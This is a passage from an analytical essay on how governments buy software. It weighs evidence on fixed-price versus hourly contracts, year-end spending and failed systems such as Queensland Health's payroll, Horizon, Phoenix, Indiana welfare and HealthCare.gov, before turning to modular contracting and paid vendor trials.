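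Jørgensen found no correlation between the size of a developer's bid and the quality of their record, so lower prices from bad developers don't seem to explain this pattern. The clients could have found cheap developers with good records, but those who concentrated on price apparently paid less attention to the records. The lack of correlation doesn't fit the theory that the cheapest seller offers the worst quality, as vendor C did in the claims example. If the same held for government software, a lowest-bid award would pick a vendor of roughly average quality, and the loss would come from passing over the best ones. However, the records may be too crude to rule out the theory, because 72% of jobs got the top rating and clients often can't judge things like maintainability when they accept the work.

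The effect of a low bid on failure barely changed when Jørgensen added each client's history of failed jobs to the calculation. He did this to check whether price-focused clients were simply worse clients. A bad history also predicted failure. The pattern was much the same among the largest 10% of jobs.

In the follow-up study of the same marketplace, the odds of failure were 83% lower when the client and developer had worked together before, a far larger difference than any in the table. Part of this must be selection, since clients don't rehire developers who let them down. But the result fits the Italian finding that contractors who won repeat awards finished faster.

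These findings are hard to apply to a $12 million claims system. The median fixed-price job on the whole marketplace cost $50 and the most expensive $30,000. A client who paid $200 for a program probably used it personally, knew within days whether it worked, and didn't have to pay for unacceptable work. An agency may wait years to see its system, and the officials who accept it are often not the people who use it. The marketplace data are good evidence that buyers who concentrate on price can overlook better vendors, but poor evidence of how much this costs a government.

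### Fixed and flexible prices in Norway

For larger projects, the best records come from a research project in which Jørgensen and his colleagues worked with Norwegian public bodies, including the tax administration and the welfare agency. They interviewed people about 35 public software projects. Some of these projects used a target price, under which the client and vendor agree on an expected cost and share any difference between it and the actual cost. A target price can have a cap, above which the vendor pays all further costs, so it becomes a fixed price once the project reaches the cap.

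Jørgensen (2018), in *Hva kjennetegner IT-prosjekter som lykkes*, a set of slides whose title means "What characterises IT projects that succeed", sorted the projects by contract:

| Contract | Went well | Problems in at least one area | Serious problems or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the hour, or target price without a cap | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Fixed price, or target price with a cap | 4 | 2 | 4 |
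| Other | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 19 projects with flexible prices, 15 went well, compared with 4 of the 10 with fixed or capped prices. If the type of contract made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20. The typical project with serious problems had a capped target price and an estimate that was too low, as one would expect from the winner's curse. The only flexible-price project with serious problems was an internal one that had trouble with its technology.

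A separate survey, covering both public and private clients, found an even sharper contrast. The figures are the shares of projects that respondents rated successful or very successful:

| Measure of success | Paid by the hour | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the client | 59% | 0% |
| Quality of the software | 24% | 22% |
| Keeping to the budget | 31% | 33% |
| Keeping to the schedule | 29% | 11% |
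| Efficiency of the work | 19% | 0% |

Clients usually choose a fixed price to control their spending, but in this survey it helped them do so practically no better than other contracts. Technical quality was also about the same. The largest difference by far was in whether the software benefited the client, as critics of fixed prices would predict.

The fixed-price group may have contained only nine projects, because every percentage in its column is a multiple of one-ninth. Even with so few projects, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one in the first row, but the true success rate of fixed-price projects could easily be well above zero.

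In another survey, 90% of respondents agreed that a capped target price made people concentrate more on the requirements specification and less on what would benefit the client most. This is close to what the multitask model predicts when a contract rewards only measurable work. Most respondents (68%) also agreed that a cap meant more administration for the client, whereas the American building trade had reported that fixed prices meant less. Software clients may have to spend more time arguing about whether a request is in the specification. However, these are opinions about contracts in general, and people tend to agree with survey statements.

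The slides also contain a much more dramatic claim, based on more than 400,000 small marketplace jobs, that fixed-price jobs were 14 times more likely to fail than others, even after adjusting for size and for the skill of the client and vendor. Jørgensen listed *Direct and indirect connections between type of contract and software project outcome* (Jørgensen, Mohagheghi and Grimstad, 2017) among the publications that formed the basis for his talks on the subject.

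The 14-fold figure is hard to accept as an effect of the contract. Nearly all jobs on vWorker had a fixed price, and about 14% of all jobs failed, so jobs paid by the hour would have to fail only about 1% of the time. Even jobs with a single bidder, where the client had usually worked with the developer before, failed 7% of the time. More likely, hourly jobs were unusual in some way the adjustments missed, or the website recorded their failures differently. A client unhappy with an hourly developer can stop ordering hours, and may have no reason to cancel the job formally or take it to arbitration.

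### Project size and skilled clients

Setting the marketplace aside, the Norwegian projects still did worse with fixed prices, and something other than the contract might explain it.

Project size is the obvious possible explanation for any link between contract type and failure, because large projects fail more often and, as Fink and Lichtenstein argue in *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing*, size also affects which contract people choose. Jørgensen's first survey found no clear link between size and success, but it covered only completed projects. When his group added projects that were never finished, the share of failures that were projects above about €10 million was two to three times those projects' share of the whole sample. On the marketplace, a job ten times as large had about twice the odds of failing.

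Project size would explain the Norwegian results only if the fixed-price projects were larger. They may have been smaller, because buyers have a reason to use fixed prices for small jobs that are easy to describe. In that case, size would make fixed prices look safer than they are. This is a guess, because Jørgensen's slides don't break the contracts down by size. In the interviews about public projects, the smallest projects had problems most often (38%), but only one of them had serious problems, compared with 23% of the largest. Neither the smallest nor the largest projects did consistently better, which makes size a less likely explanation.

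The client's skill is a stronger alternative explanation. In about a third of the 35 projects, the client managed the developers individually instead of leaving staffing to the vendor, and only 8% of those projects had problems. Interviewees found it hard to manage developers this way under a fixed or target price, because the vendor then expects to decide who does the work. All six projects in which the client picked developers from several vendors succeeded, while 67% of the projects with one large vendor and a fixed-price type of contract had problems.

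Jørgensen thinks the contract causes part of this difference. In his account, a client with a fixed price focuses more on price when choosing the vendor, is less involved in the project, and treats every change as a risk. The vendor sticks to the specification and skimps on quality if it is losing money. His survey gives some support to the point about changes, since 67% of the projects whose requirements or solutions changed a lot delivered good benefits, compared with 21% of those that changed little or not at all.

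But differences in agencies' staff could also explain these facts. An agency with good technical staff is willing to pay by the hour because it can supervise developers, while an agency without such staff asks for a fixed price because it fears an open-ended bill. The first agency's project would then go better under either contract. If this is the whole explanation, moving the weaker agency to hourly payment would only remove its protection against high costs.

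The interview study's slides sort projects by the form of contract as people experienced it, and those people already knew how the project had turned out. A target price with a cap may feel like a flexible contract if costs stay below the cap, and like a fixed price if the two sides dispute the cap. Some projects may therefore be in the fixed-price row because they went badly.

The Norwegian studies make it likely that fixed prices are risky for software whose requirements will change, especially because the theory predicted it. They can't show how much of the difference between contract types would remain if the same agency used both. The White House order of April 2026 could produce better evidence, since it pushes both skilled and unskilled US agencies toward fixed prices. Researchers could compare similar purchases before and after the order, as Carril did with the simple procedure, but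 they would need some record of how well the software served its users.

### IT projects bought in the last week of the year

Some federal projects go wrong for reasons that have little to do with specifications or prices, such as budget deadlines. US agencies generally have to commit their annual budgets by 30 September or return the money to the Treasury. A Defense Department employee described contractors camping outside purchasing offices on that day in case money became available.

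Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending*, studied 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. Agencies spent 8.7% of the year's contract money in the last week, almost five times the average for other weeks. A former purchasing officer on the West Coast told them that a call came from the East Coast every 30 September at 9 p.m. Pacific time, just after the budget year had ended in the East. The caller asked whether the officer could spend more in the remaining three hours. Consistent with this account, small contracts in the Pacific time zone jumped 75% on the last day.

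To find out whether the rush led to worse purchases, the two economists used the IT Dashboard, the same federal website that Carril later used. Their sample contained 686 major projects with planned spending of $130 billion. The website scored each project out of 10 for cost, for schedule and for the chief information officer's evaluation of whether it would meet its goals. The overall rating was the average of the three scores or the officer's score, whichever was lower. For example, a project that was exactly on budget and on time but got 2 out of 5 from the officer, which converts to 2.5 points, would average 7.5 but receive an overall rating of 2.5.

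The average project scored 7.1. Projects whose first contract dated from the last week of the budget year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score. If a project bought at another time had a 50% chance of scoring below some level, the chance for one bought in the last week would be about 69 to 85%. Liebman and Mahoney tested several other explanations and rejected them.

They suggest two reasons for the lower scores. An agency that will lose any money it doesn't spend may fund a project that it would have turned down in March, and its contracting staff have less time for each purchase when so many arrive together. Hurried staff may also write worse requirements, so poor specifications could still cause some of the damage. But haste would be the reason for those poor specifications, and replacing a fixed price with an hourly one would not give the staff more time.

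The Justice Department has special permission to carry unused IT money into the next year. It spent 3.4% of its IT money in the last week of the year, compared with 9.3% of its other contract money, and its year-end IT projects scored no worse than the rest. Liebman and Mahoney caution that the quality result comes from a small number of contracts. Their model suggests that even a short grace period for spending leftover money would bring almost three-quarters of the benefit of letting agencies keep it for another year.

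## Official inquiries into failed government systems

When a large system fails publicly, a government may ask a judge or an auditor to find out why. These investigators can read the bids, the contract and the internal emails, and some can question witnesses under oath. An inquiry can therefore find out who relaxed a payroll system's acceptance test and why, whereas a database of projects might record only that the system arrived 19 months late.

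Inquiries can't show how often these problems occur, because governments rarely investigate systems that work. The Norwegian records suggested that about one software project in ten fails. If officials also rushed the other nine and gave them to low bidders, inquiries would not have recorded it. Inquiries also can't test whether a project would have succeeded under a different contract. The people who know most about a failure have reasons to protect themselves. Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, complained that many witnesses claimed not to remember important events and that some gave dishonest answers.

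With those limits in mind, we can compare five well-known failures by what the government specified, how it chose the vendor, how it paid, and what the users got.

### Queensland Health's payroll

In March 2010 the Australian state of Queensland moved its health department to a new payroll system, which paid many of the department's roughly 80,000 employees wrongly or not at all. Richard Chesterman, a retired judge whom the state appointed to investigate, thought it might be the country's worst failure of public administration.

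The payroll system began as part of a program to give every department the same finance and payroll software. CorpTech, a state agency, ran the program with contractors on time-and-materials terms, which Chesterman described as costly and not always efficient. By 2007 the work was well behind schedule and about A$108 million remained in the budget. The state decided to hand the whole program to one company. Chesterman found no evidence that anyone had seriously analysed whether this was a good idea.

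Bidders gave a first price between late July and early August 2007 and a final one that October:

| Bidder | First price (A$) | Final price (A$) | Final score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 156–190 million | 98 million | 3.38 |
| Accenture | about 175 million | 176 million | 3.31 |
| Logica (finance software only) | about 116 million | 118–120 million | 1.77 |

Logica's score was too low to qualify. To compare the other two, the evaluators divided each bidder's score by its price for the first phase of the work. IBM got 3.38 / 78.5, or 0.043, and Accenture got 3.31 / 123, or 0.027. The state had scored quality in detail, but Accenture could not have won at its price even with a perfect score of 5, which would have given it only 0.041. Chesterman concluded that price was "probably the critical factor".

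The evaluation panels at first preferred Accenture's bid. The consultant who was in practice running the process persuaded them to score the bids again and give IBM more credit for innovation. IBM proposed to calculate pay with a rostering program called Workbrain, which would be quicker and cheaper than the usual method. The panels accepted this on condition that other customers confirmed it worked. None did, but the state signed the contract anyway. Chesterman called the consultant's intervention grossly improper, though he found no evidence of corruption. He also found that IBM employees had misused a competitor's confidential information, which the state didn't know at the time. A defender of strict rules could reasonably cite this case, since such rules are supposed to prevent the kind of influence the consultant used.

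Nobody properly checked the price. The official who took over the assessment had joined CorpTech after the tender opened and had never worked on a government purchase. No one mentioned that IBM's price had fallen by at least A$58 million in about two months, while its competitors' prices had barely moved. Accenture had warned senior officials that the program couldn't be done within the remaining budget, although they had reason to discount this because Accenture wanted to charge more.

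By October 2008 the expected cost of IBM's work on the whole program had risen to about A$181 million, close to Accenture's bid. IBM may have suffered the winner's curse, it may have bid low deliberately and expected to recover the money later, or the program may have grown after signing, as IBM's witnesses said. Chesterman suspected that IBM had set its price to fit the state's budget, but said he couldn't make a definite finding. A judge with access to the company's emails and staff still couldn't tell these explanations apart, so a high final bill is weak evidence for any one of them in cases nobody has investigated.

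The state then cancelled everything except the payroll, which was priced separately at A$6.19 million. IEEE Spectrum's *Outstanding Success or Nightmare Payroll System* described that price as fixed.

### A payroll that nobody had defined

Queensland's officials specified far too little for their health payroll system, although the usual complaint about government software is that officials specify too much. The state and IBM allowed about a month to define what the payroll had to do. Queensland Health had more than 200 different allowances and over 24,000 combinations of pay rules, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010). A hospital group that later succeeded in replacing its own personnel system spent three years on the same step.

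The new payroll system was meant to be temporary, with minimal functions, because officials feared the old one would soon break down. To save time, IBM started from the housing department's system. Housing had no rosters and only a few groups of pay rules, while the health department had 221. Chesterman thought the best way to learn what was needed would have been to sit beside the payroll clerks and watch them work, but the people in charge of scoping skipped this because they had no time.

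IBM warned in its scope documents that several issues were still open and that settling them might mean changing the contract. The two sides eventually agreed on about 220 changes, and the price rose to A$25.7 million, more than four times the original. One change, which cost A$9 million, was meant to settle the scope for good, but at least six more changes followed.

The two sides also disagreed about what the contract required. IBM argued that a developer can know what correct pay is only from the customer's requirements, and that its duty was to build what they described. Some officials thought they had bought a system that would pay people correctly, even if the documents left things out. Chesterman called the officials' view unjustified and grossly negligent, because IBM had been clear about the limits of its promise. But he also thought IBM must have known that what it had defined could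 not work as a payroll system.

This is close to critics' complaint that under a fixed specification, the vendor builds what is in the document even if the result is useless. In this case, though, the document was too short. In the Bajari–Tadelis model, a fixed price on an incomplete design leads to haggling over every change, and Queensland went through 220 rounds of it. A longer specification would have helped, and so would a form of payment that didn't require the two sides to renegotiate each time they learned something.

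The acceptance test should still have stopped the launch. Under the test plan, a wrong pay result counted as a major defect, and the system could not leave user testing with any major defects. Testers the department had hired from an outside firm found 2,422 defects over four rounds and warned that there were probably more serious ones they hadn't found. The state and IBM downgraded many of the defects, then changed the rule so that the system could pass with major defects if there was a plan to manage them. The Queensland Audit Office noted that nobody had tested whether staff could use the system in their normal work.

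Officials went ahead because they thought the old payroll might fail completely. By May 2012 the department needed 1,010 payroll staff, who made more than 200,000 manual interventions every fortnight. The accounting firm KPMG estimated that running the system would cost A$1.25 billion over eight years. The state had released IBM from all claims in September 2010, although its lawyers had advised that a lawsuit might be worth as much as A$88 million.

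The state had asked Chesterman to recommend changes to its purchasing policies, and he recommended none. He blamed needless haste and officials who didn't do their jobs, and thought that following the existing rules would have prevented the failure. He was probably right about the haste, but careful officials using the same evaluation formula would have favoured IBM's bid just as strongly, unless they had also refused to believe its price. Chesterman also accepted that no one could know whether another contractor would have done better.

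### Horizon and payment only for a working system

Governments can try to avoid bad systems by paying vendors nothing until the system works. The British government tried this in May 1996, when the Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters hired Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL. Pathway was to replace paper benefit payments with a magnetic card and computerise about 19,000 post offices. The post office part became known as Horizon.

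ICL Pathway's contract was one of the first computer contracts under the Private Finance Initiative, a policy of having companies finance public projects and recover the money later. The company explained in a memorandum that it would design, build, finance and run the system, take on all the initial risks, and receive a fee for each transaction. The government expected to pay about £1 billion. A vendor on these terms has even more at stake than one with a fixed price, because it loses money every month the system is late.

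The system was late despite the terms. The plan allowed ten months to reach a live trial of the full system, but nearly three years later Pathway still hadn't reached it. In May 1999 the government dropped the benefit card and kept only the automation of post offices.

The National Audit Office's *The Cancellation of the Benefits Payment Card project* (2000) traced much of the trouble to the specification. The buyers had settled the broad requirements before inviting bids but decided, with the shortlisted bidders' agreement, not to finish the detailed ones before choosing a vendor. The signed contract contained some 289 "agreements to agree", which were details the parties would settle later. Some were trivial, such as the design of the logos on the card, but others mattered more. Pathway, the chosen vendor, had to settle 127 of them with both buyers jointly. The Benefits Agency's parent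 department wanted tight security against fraud, while Post Office Counters wanted to attract as many customers as possible.

Pathway told the auditors that it had expected to clear the whole list within three months. When that didn't happen, it obtained an amendment that freed it from liability for delays caused by failures to agree. The government had paid to put the risk of delay on the vendor, then took part of it back because it hadn't decided what it wanted. In December 1997 Pathway said it could continue only if prices rose by 30%, or if the contract was extended by five years and prices rose by 5%.

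The selection process looks better than Queensland's. The auditors saw no sign of impropriety and found that the buyers had evaluated the bids diligently. The buyers listed the risks for each of the three shortlisted bidders, but they left out two important ones for Pathway: its timetable was very ambitious, and it had given too little information about the staff and other resources it would use. An official comparing bids can easily mistake an optimistic timetable or price for a sign of an efficient vendor.

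The form of payment may have made the buyers less careful. The auditors described a perception at the time that the buyers had less need to know how the supplier's system would work, since the supplier was responsible for delivering it. Queensland's officials made much the same mistake when they handed their program to a single contractor.

The risk transfer did cost the vendor money. According to the National Audit Office, ICL recorded a charge of £180 million in its accounts. But Post Office Counters recorded a charge of £571 million, and the Department of Social Security wasted about £127 million developing its own systems to work with the card. By these figures, the two public buyers lost nearly four times as much as ICL. The department also gave up more than £300 million in savings from preventing fraud.

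The worst harm came later, when Horizon showed false shortfalls in the accounts of subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices, and courts convicted hundreds of them of crimes such as theft and false accounting. The 1996 contract doesn't fully explain those convictions, because the Post Office also chose to believe the software over the people who used it. But a fee per transaction gives a vendor no direct reason to help a subpostmaster find out why the accounts don't balance.

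### Phoenix and a budget set too early

Canada's Phoenix pay system went wrong in a different way, since the vendor told the government early on that the job would cost much more than planned. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) describes a project that began in 2009 to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees in 101 departments and agencies. The government also wanted to move the pay work of nearly half of those organizations into one central office and save money.

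The government hired IBM in 2011 to help design and build the new system. In the spring of 2012, after the planning phase, IBM estimated that it would cost C$274 million. The Treasury Board, which controls federal spending, had approved C$155 million three years earlier. According to IT Business' *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’*, the department in charge didn't ask for more money. Instead, its executives worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget, which meant cutting about 43% of the estimated cost.

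The Phoenix executives removed or postponed important functions, shortened the tests and dropped a pilot that would have tried the system on a smaller scale first. Michael Ferguson, then the auditor general, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in June 2018 that they had made these decisions, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. One of the missing functions was retroactive pay, which employees are owed when, for example, a raise takes effect from an earlier date. Phoenix couldn't process requests for it at launch, as the audit passages in Canadian HR Reporter's *An ‘incomprehensible failure’* show.

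The department didn't tell the Treasury Board about the cuts, though it knew they might leave Phoenix unable to pay people accurately. It never tested the system as a whole before using it, according to *Bureau du vérificateur général du Canada*, a summary of the Canadian audit written by NIK, Poland's state audit office. It also eliminated 700 jobs for pay specialists, which left fewer people to correct the errors by hand. Marie Lemay, the department's most senior official, told the hearing that the project had put cost and deadlines first, and apologised for the heavy toll on employees, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

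Ferguson called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight, but the decision to stay within the budget is easier to understand. Asking for C$119 million more would have meant admitting that the original estimate was wrong and perhaps losing the project, while a missing function would cause trouble only after launch. Executives judged on cost and deadlines, like vendors on a fixed price, have an incentive to save money on whatever nobody is measuring.

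Phoenix also shows how a system can meet its requirements and fail its users without any deception by the vendor. The buyer removed retroactive pay from the requirements, so a system without it could pass. A better vendor would not have restored the function, and a different form of contract might not have either, as long as the executives refused to ask for more money.

### Indiana and the measures in a welfare contract

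Indiana paid for a service as well as software. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the state's welfare system "broken", with many errors, fraud and very poor service. The state hired IBM to modernize how people apply for benefits and how officials decide who qualifies. Justice Steven David (2016), writing for the Indiana Supreme Court, described a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract that the state ended in less than three years.

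The contract contained performance standards and indicators that the state could use to judge IBM's work. This seems better than a list of software features, because an indicator can measure what happens to applicants, but the state's choice of indicators matters a great deal.

Suppose a welfare contract rewards the vendor for deciding 95% of applications within 30 days, and an application arrives without a pay slip. One worker might phone the applicant, wait a week for the document and approve the claim on day 28. Another might reject it on day 5 because it is incomplete. Both decisions count as on time, but the rejection takes much less work. If the rejected applicant reapplies, the vendor can record another timely decision. The vendor could meet the target every month and comply with the contract while families who qualify for food assistance go without it.

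Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this kind of behaviour wherever speed is easy to measure and helpfulness is not. The state could reduce the problem by also checking a sample of rejections and charging the vendor for wrong ones. It could count an application as finished only when the applicant has received benefits or turned out not to qualify.

The court findings show that IBM failed by the contract's own measures. Its work led to mishandled documents, high staff turnover, and long delays in meeting applicants and processing their applications, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices*. Indiana is therefore weaker evidence than critics of such contracts might hope that a vendor can meet its targets and still serve applicants badly, though it is a good example of how hard it is to enforce a contract for good service.

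Both sides sued. In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, ruled that the state had not proved a material breach, meaning one that goes to the core of the agreement. He said that "neither party deserves to win this case" (Law360, 2012), and blamed both misguided policy and corporate ambition. His ruling brought what the state owed IBM to $52 million.

The appeals court reversed the trial judge's ruling on the breach. The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court* quotes Chief Judge Nancy Vaidik, who said the "heart of this contract" was serving poor people while obeying federal law. In her view, IBM had failed to do that after 36 months and $437 million.

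The Indiana Supreme Court agreed in 2016 that the breach was material, but reached that result by looking at the performance standards and indicators and judging IBM's failures against the contract as a whole. The two approaches gave the same answer for IBM, but they might not for the vendor in the invented example, which meets its 30-day target by rejecting people. A court that asks about the heart of the contract could find a breach, while one that starts from the indicators might find that the vendor had done what it promised. A government that wants to be able to act against such a vendor would do well to write the purpose into the contract and state that the vendor's performance will be judged against it.

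The case then went back to the trial court to set damages. The court awarded the state $128 million and credited IBM with about $49.5 million in fees, so IBM owed roughly $78 million (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019). The Indiana Supreme Court upheld most of this decision in 2019, with one justice dissenting over $125 million of the damages (Indiana Courts, 2019). The first judgment, on the same contract and events, had left the state owing IBM $52 million. The final ruling came about a decade after the contract ended and gave nothing to applicants who had gone without benefits in 2008.

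### HealthCare.gov and cost-reimbursement

The failure of HealthCare.gov suggests that fixed prices are not the main reason government systems fail. Americans use the site to buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, and it broke down when it opened in October 2013. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, had awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies to build the site and the systems behind it. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed the records of all 60 contracts and studied six key ones in depth.

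Five of those six contracts reimbursed the vendor's costs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS failed to fully vet contractors, OIG says*. CMS's estimate of the six contracts' total value rose 78%, from $464 million initially to $824 million by 2014. The largest contractor, CGI Federal, had a cost-reimbursement contract, so if the site didn't work, CMS could withhold part of the fee but still had to pay the costs. According to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. paid HealthCare.gov contractor $4 million to fix its own mess* (2015), this left the agency with little power to recover its spending on repairs.

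The White House's 2026 order against cost-reimbursement describes this problem fairly well. But CMS had a plausible reason for choosing cost-reimbursement. It argued in its contract files that it couldn't use fixed prices because the work was too uncertain to cost accurately. The inspector general found these statements too general, according to Nextgov's *IG details fundamental flaws in HealthCare.gov IT acquisition* (2015). Yet both federal rules and the Bajari–Tadelis model favour repaying costs when the work is uncertain. Queensland fixed a price for work that was just as uncertain, and its payroll contract grew by more than 300%.

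A better criticism is that CMS chose a form of contract that needs close supervision and then didn't supervise it. CMS named no company as lead integrator to make the different vendors' parts work together. It sent only two of the six largest contracts to its own review board before awarding them. HHS OIG's *CMS Did Not Always Manage and Oversee Contractor Performance* reports that officials didn't always notice delays and poor work, and that one contractor incurred unauthorized costs.

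CMS hired a systems integrator, ended its contract with CGI Federal, and fixed enough of the site's problems for millions of people to enrol. A later case study by HHS OIG, based on 86 interviews and thousands of documents, covered five years of the project, including the breakdown and the repair. The form of payment may have helped, as the model predicts, because CMS could order repairs without first arguing about whether each one was a defect or a change. But the site's failure was a political emergency for the president, and CMS would probably have found the money and staff under any contract.

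### Which causes were present

None of these five cases clearly combines the rigid specification, low bid and fixed price that critics usually describe. Queensland comes closest, but its specification was much too thin. Specifying less in advance would not have saved the Queensland payroll system or the benefit card unless the buyers had also changed how they paid. In both cases the vendor took on the cost of delivering something that it and the buyer hadn't yet defined, and the two sides spent years arguing about who should pay for the missing parts.

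HealthCare.gov avoided that mismatch but still failed at launch. It is the best evidence here that a flexible contract needs a capable buyer, and it fits the Norwegian finding that projects went better when the client managed the developers itself. The two payroll cases suggest that a buyer's own deadline or budget can do as much damage as a vendor's incentives. In both cases, officials weakened a test that could have warned them or stopped the launch.

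The table marks a cause as unconfirmed where the evidence above doesn't settle the matter.

| Case | Fixed specification | Winner chosen mainly on price | Fixed-price contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland payroll | Partly: agreed early, but badly incomplete | Yes, probably | Reportedly, with about 220 changes |
| Horizon | Partly: 289 details left open | Unconfirmed | No: a fee per transaction, with the vendor financing the work |
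| Phoenix | Partly: cut to fit the budget after the contract award | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed, but the budget was fixed |
| Indiana welfare | Performance standards and indicators | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| HealthCare.gov | No: CMS described the work as uncertain | Unconfirmed | No: costs repaid in five of six key contracts |

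## Trials of other ways to buy: modular contracts, frequent delivery and paid trials

Some governments and companies have tried buying software in small parts, releasing it to users early, paying several vendors to do a sample of the work, or building it themselves. Most of the evidence comes from people who used these methods and recommend them. Only one of the studies below used random assignment, and it covered 16 small jobs.

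### A small contract from objective to release

18F, the former software team inside GSA, wrote guides for agencies that want to hire a team of developers instead of ordering a finished system. 18F's *Buying custom software development services* recommends a short statement of objectives, a time-and-materials contract with a price ceiling, and a plan for checking code quality.

Suppose the claims agency follows this advice. It first divides the system into parts that are useful on their own, such as finding a claim, calculating a benefit and sending letters, and buys each part separately. This approach, called modular contracting, goes back to the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, the law that people on the GPS project believed required their service bus.

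18F advised agencies to keep each contract under $10 million and under three years. Its sample budget for a team of nine is $1.96 million a year, or about $5.9 million for three years, so the $12 million for the claims system would pay for two such teams over that period.

In *Federal Field Guide*, Jaquith, Rowland and colleagues recommend that an agency try to put a trivial web page through its own approval and hosting process before inviting bids. They recommend this because contractors sometimes wait months for access to the systems where their software will run, and can bill for that time.

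The agency then writes its objective, such as letting caseworkers find any claim quickly, even if some details are missing. It adds a first list of tasks and any constraints, such as security rules. According to 18F's *Agile software development solicitation template*, the resulting solicitation is typically 20 pages or less. Bidders reply in about five pages, submit code they have written before, and answer questions in an interview. Officials give price less weight than technical approach, staffing and experience, and they discuss each proposal's strengths and weaknesses instead of adding up scores. 18F expected the process to take four to 12 weeks from the call for bids to the award.

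The agency also appoints a product owner, a government employee who decides what the developers work on next and whether to accept the result. Jaquith and colleagues consider this a full-time job. They want product owners to be able to refuse anyone's request for a feature that users don't need, and they criticise agencies where a governance board sets the requirements by vote.

After winning the contract, the developers spend time with caseworkers and then work in cycles of one or two weeks, as 18F's *Working with a vendor development team* describes. In the first cycle, the product owner might ask for a search by name and date of birth, and agree with the developers that it is done when a caseworker can find a test claim within 30 seconds. At the end of the cycle, the developers demonstrate the search and put the code in a government-owned repository. The quality plan requires the code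 to be tested, documented and secure, among other things.

A caseworker who tries the search says that half the claims arrive without a date of birth, so the product owner moves a search by address to the top of the list for the next cycle. This doesn't require a change order, because the hourly rates cover whatever the team works on, but something lower on the list may never get built.

A few months later, a dozen caseworkers start using the search on real claims while their colleagues stay on the old system. The team fixes the problems they find, releases the search to everyone, and checks whether it has saved time. The agency can tell Congress in advance how much it will spend and when the contract will end, but not exactly which features it will get.

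### Whether smaller contracts are safer

Jaquith and colleagues support small contracts by comparing Standish's 13% success rate for large government projects with 57% for those below $1 million. Even if these figures are right, they don't show that splitting a large project helps. Small projects are usually simpler, whereas four contracts for parts of one claims system might be as complicated as one contract for all of it. If all four parts had to work, and each independently had a 57% chance of success, the whole system would have about an 11% chance, slightly below the 13% for large projects.

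Splitting a project therefore helps only if each part is useful without the others, or if the agency can replace a failed part at low cost. Jørgensen also recommends dividing very large projects, provided this makes them less complex.

HealthCare.gov, which had 60 contracts and no lead integrator, shows the risk of dividing a system among many contractors. 18F's method offers some protection against parts that don't fit together. The parts exchange data through defined interfaces, the government installs the software itself, and the agency replaces the old system gradually instead of on a single day. These precautions are sensible, but the guides base them on 18F's own experience and don't compare similar systems bought whole and in parts. The chief information officer of the Federal Election Commission called working with 18F "a game-changer," but this was in a testimonial on 18F's website,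 which is unlikely to feature disappointed clients.

### Flexible scope and frequent delivery in Norway

Agile development means working in short cycles with regular feedback from users. The best evidence on it comes from the same Norwegian research that found more trouble under fixed prices. Among the 35 public projects in the interview study, 87% of those that combined agile development with a flexible scope went well, compared with 58% of those that were described as agile but had a fixed scope.

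The percentages are consistent with 13 of 15 projects and 11 of 19. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

Of the projects, 94% delivered something along the way, but only 20% frequently put new versions into real use. All of that 20% went well. Of the projects that delivered often but put only a few versions into use, 71% went well. Half of those that delivered often but put nothing into use along the way had problems. For example, a vendor can demonstrate a tool for searching claims every two weeks for a year without anyone learning that caseworkers can't use it on real claims.

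The separate survey of public and private projects gave a similar picture. The table shows how much higher the share of successful projects was when a project used each practice, in percentage points:

| Measure of success | Agile development | Frequent delivery into use | Flexible scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the client | +16 | +22 | +29 |
| Functionality | +22 | +29 | +16 |
| Technical quality | +21 | +6 | +32 |
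| Keeping to the budget | +2 | +22 | +29 |
| Keeping to the schedule | +8 | +11 | +24 |
| Efficiency of the work | +11 | +5 | +24 |

Agile projects that neither delivered software into use frequently nor had the client evaluate it thoroughly did worse than projects that weren't agile. An agency may therefore gain nothing by asking for "agile" in a contract with 800 fixed requirements.

Flexible scope is associated with better results on every measure, including the budget. But it is easier to keep a project within budget if features can be dropped, and respondents may still have called such a project a success. Frequent delivery could also be a result of success rather than a cause, because a project in serious trouble has nothing to release. The three practices often went together with hourly pay and a closely involved client, so the table can't show how much each practice contributed.

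In *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?*, Jørgensen (2018) surveyed 122 Norwegian projects and concluded that agile methods also suit large projects, perhaps especially so, although some managers think they work only for small ones. Like the table, the survey relies on what people in the projects reported.

### Paying several vendors for a sample

In the earlier example, vendors C and D could write the same promises in their proposals. An agency could find out more by paying both to build a small piece of the system, and then hire the better one. Jørgensen's *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing* describes a telecom company that tried this. It gave two similar projects, one each, to two vendors that looked equally good on price, competence and references. Each vendor had a team of about 20 people.

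One vendor delivered everything on time and with good quality. The other delivered about 70% of the features by the deadline and cost about 1.5 times as much, including the company's own extra work, so each of its features cost roughly twice as much. The company gave its later work to the first vendor and was very happy with it.

Jørgensen also ran an experiment on the vWorker marketplace in 2012. He posted an 11-page specification for a small database system and received 16 proposals, priced from $99 to $15,660. He hired six vendors to build the same system, all with suitable experience and average ratings of at least 9.65 out of 10 from earlier clients.

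| Vendor | Price | Hours worked | Major errors in acceptance test | Vendor's estimate for a later extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $412 | 29 | 4 | 2 hours |
| B | $799 | 84 | 13 | 12 hours |
| C | $1,250 | 187 | 7 | 22 hours |
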